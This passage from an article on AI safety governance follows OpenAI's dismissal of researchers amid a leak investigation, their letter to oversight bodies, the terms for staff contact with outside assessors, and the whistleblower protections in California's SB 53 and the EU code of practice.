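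The leak investigation gives OpenAI a motive other than punishing criticism, since most companies would look hard for someone who revealed an unreleased design. But the researchers' safety concerns were about that same design. Anyone who worked seriously on those concerns would have known about it and talked to people like Greenblatt, which would have made them look like a suspect. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which motive OpenAI had. There may have been a breach that the company can't describe without revealing more secrets, even if nobody told the researchers what they had done wrong. OpenAI could help settle this by giving each of them a written explanation and letting them publish it with the technical details removed.

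On 8 October, the three published a letter to several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set clear procedures for staff who deal with outsiders. They wrote that they had improvised some of those procedures because the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly, saying they agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models needed a commitment from the whole industry.

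The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. That had not happened by November, when METR was one of the four assessors. Their other fear is harder to check. Korbak, who is in a dispute with the company, told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. His evidence is second-hand, but the fear would be reasonable. Staff had seen OpenAI dismiss its chief contact with an assessor, who says he was fired over how he communicated with that assessor, and they did not know what he had done wrong.

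The November terms partly address this. An employee on Apollo's approved list now has permission to talk, which Korbak thought he had too. An employee who isn't on the list is worse off, because OpenAI finds out if they approach the assessors. Under Anthropic's terms, employees can assume they may speak about any subject that isn't excluded. But model designs are excluded, so those terms would not have protected a conversation about the design at the centre of OpenAI's leak investigation.

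### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is the most relevant law in force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. In its governance framework, OpenAI described catastrophic risks as including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

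The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Balesni's conversations with a board member and a senior executive might qualify, if he had good reason to believe the danger was that serious, but a message to METR would not, because this act doesn't cover reports to private assessors. The gap matters more as labs rely on assessors to find problems their own review procedures miss.

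The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating how a company organizes its safety work. Companies that sign it commit to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks and giving the people responsible enough resources. OpenAI met the first commitment largely by naming legal entities. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with the California act, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the European code.

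Neither the act nor the code requires a separate safety team, a head of preparedness or a reporting line outside research. A lab can merge or dissolve such a team without breaking either, as long as it still does what its published framework promises. This requirement gives the Safety Advisory Group's review some legal weight if the courts treat the review as part of OpenAI's published framework, but it doesn't govern who writes the reports the group reads.
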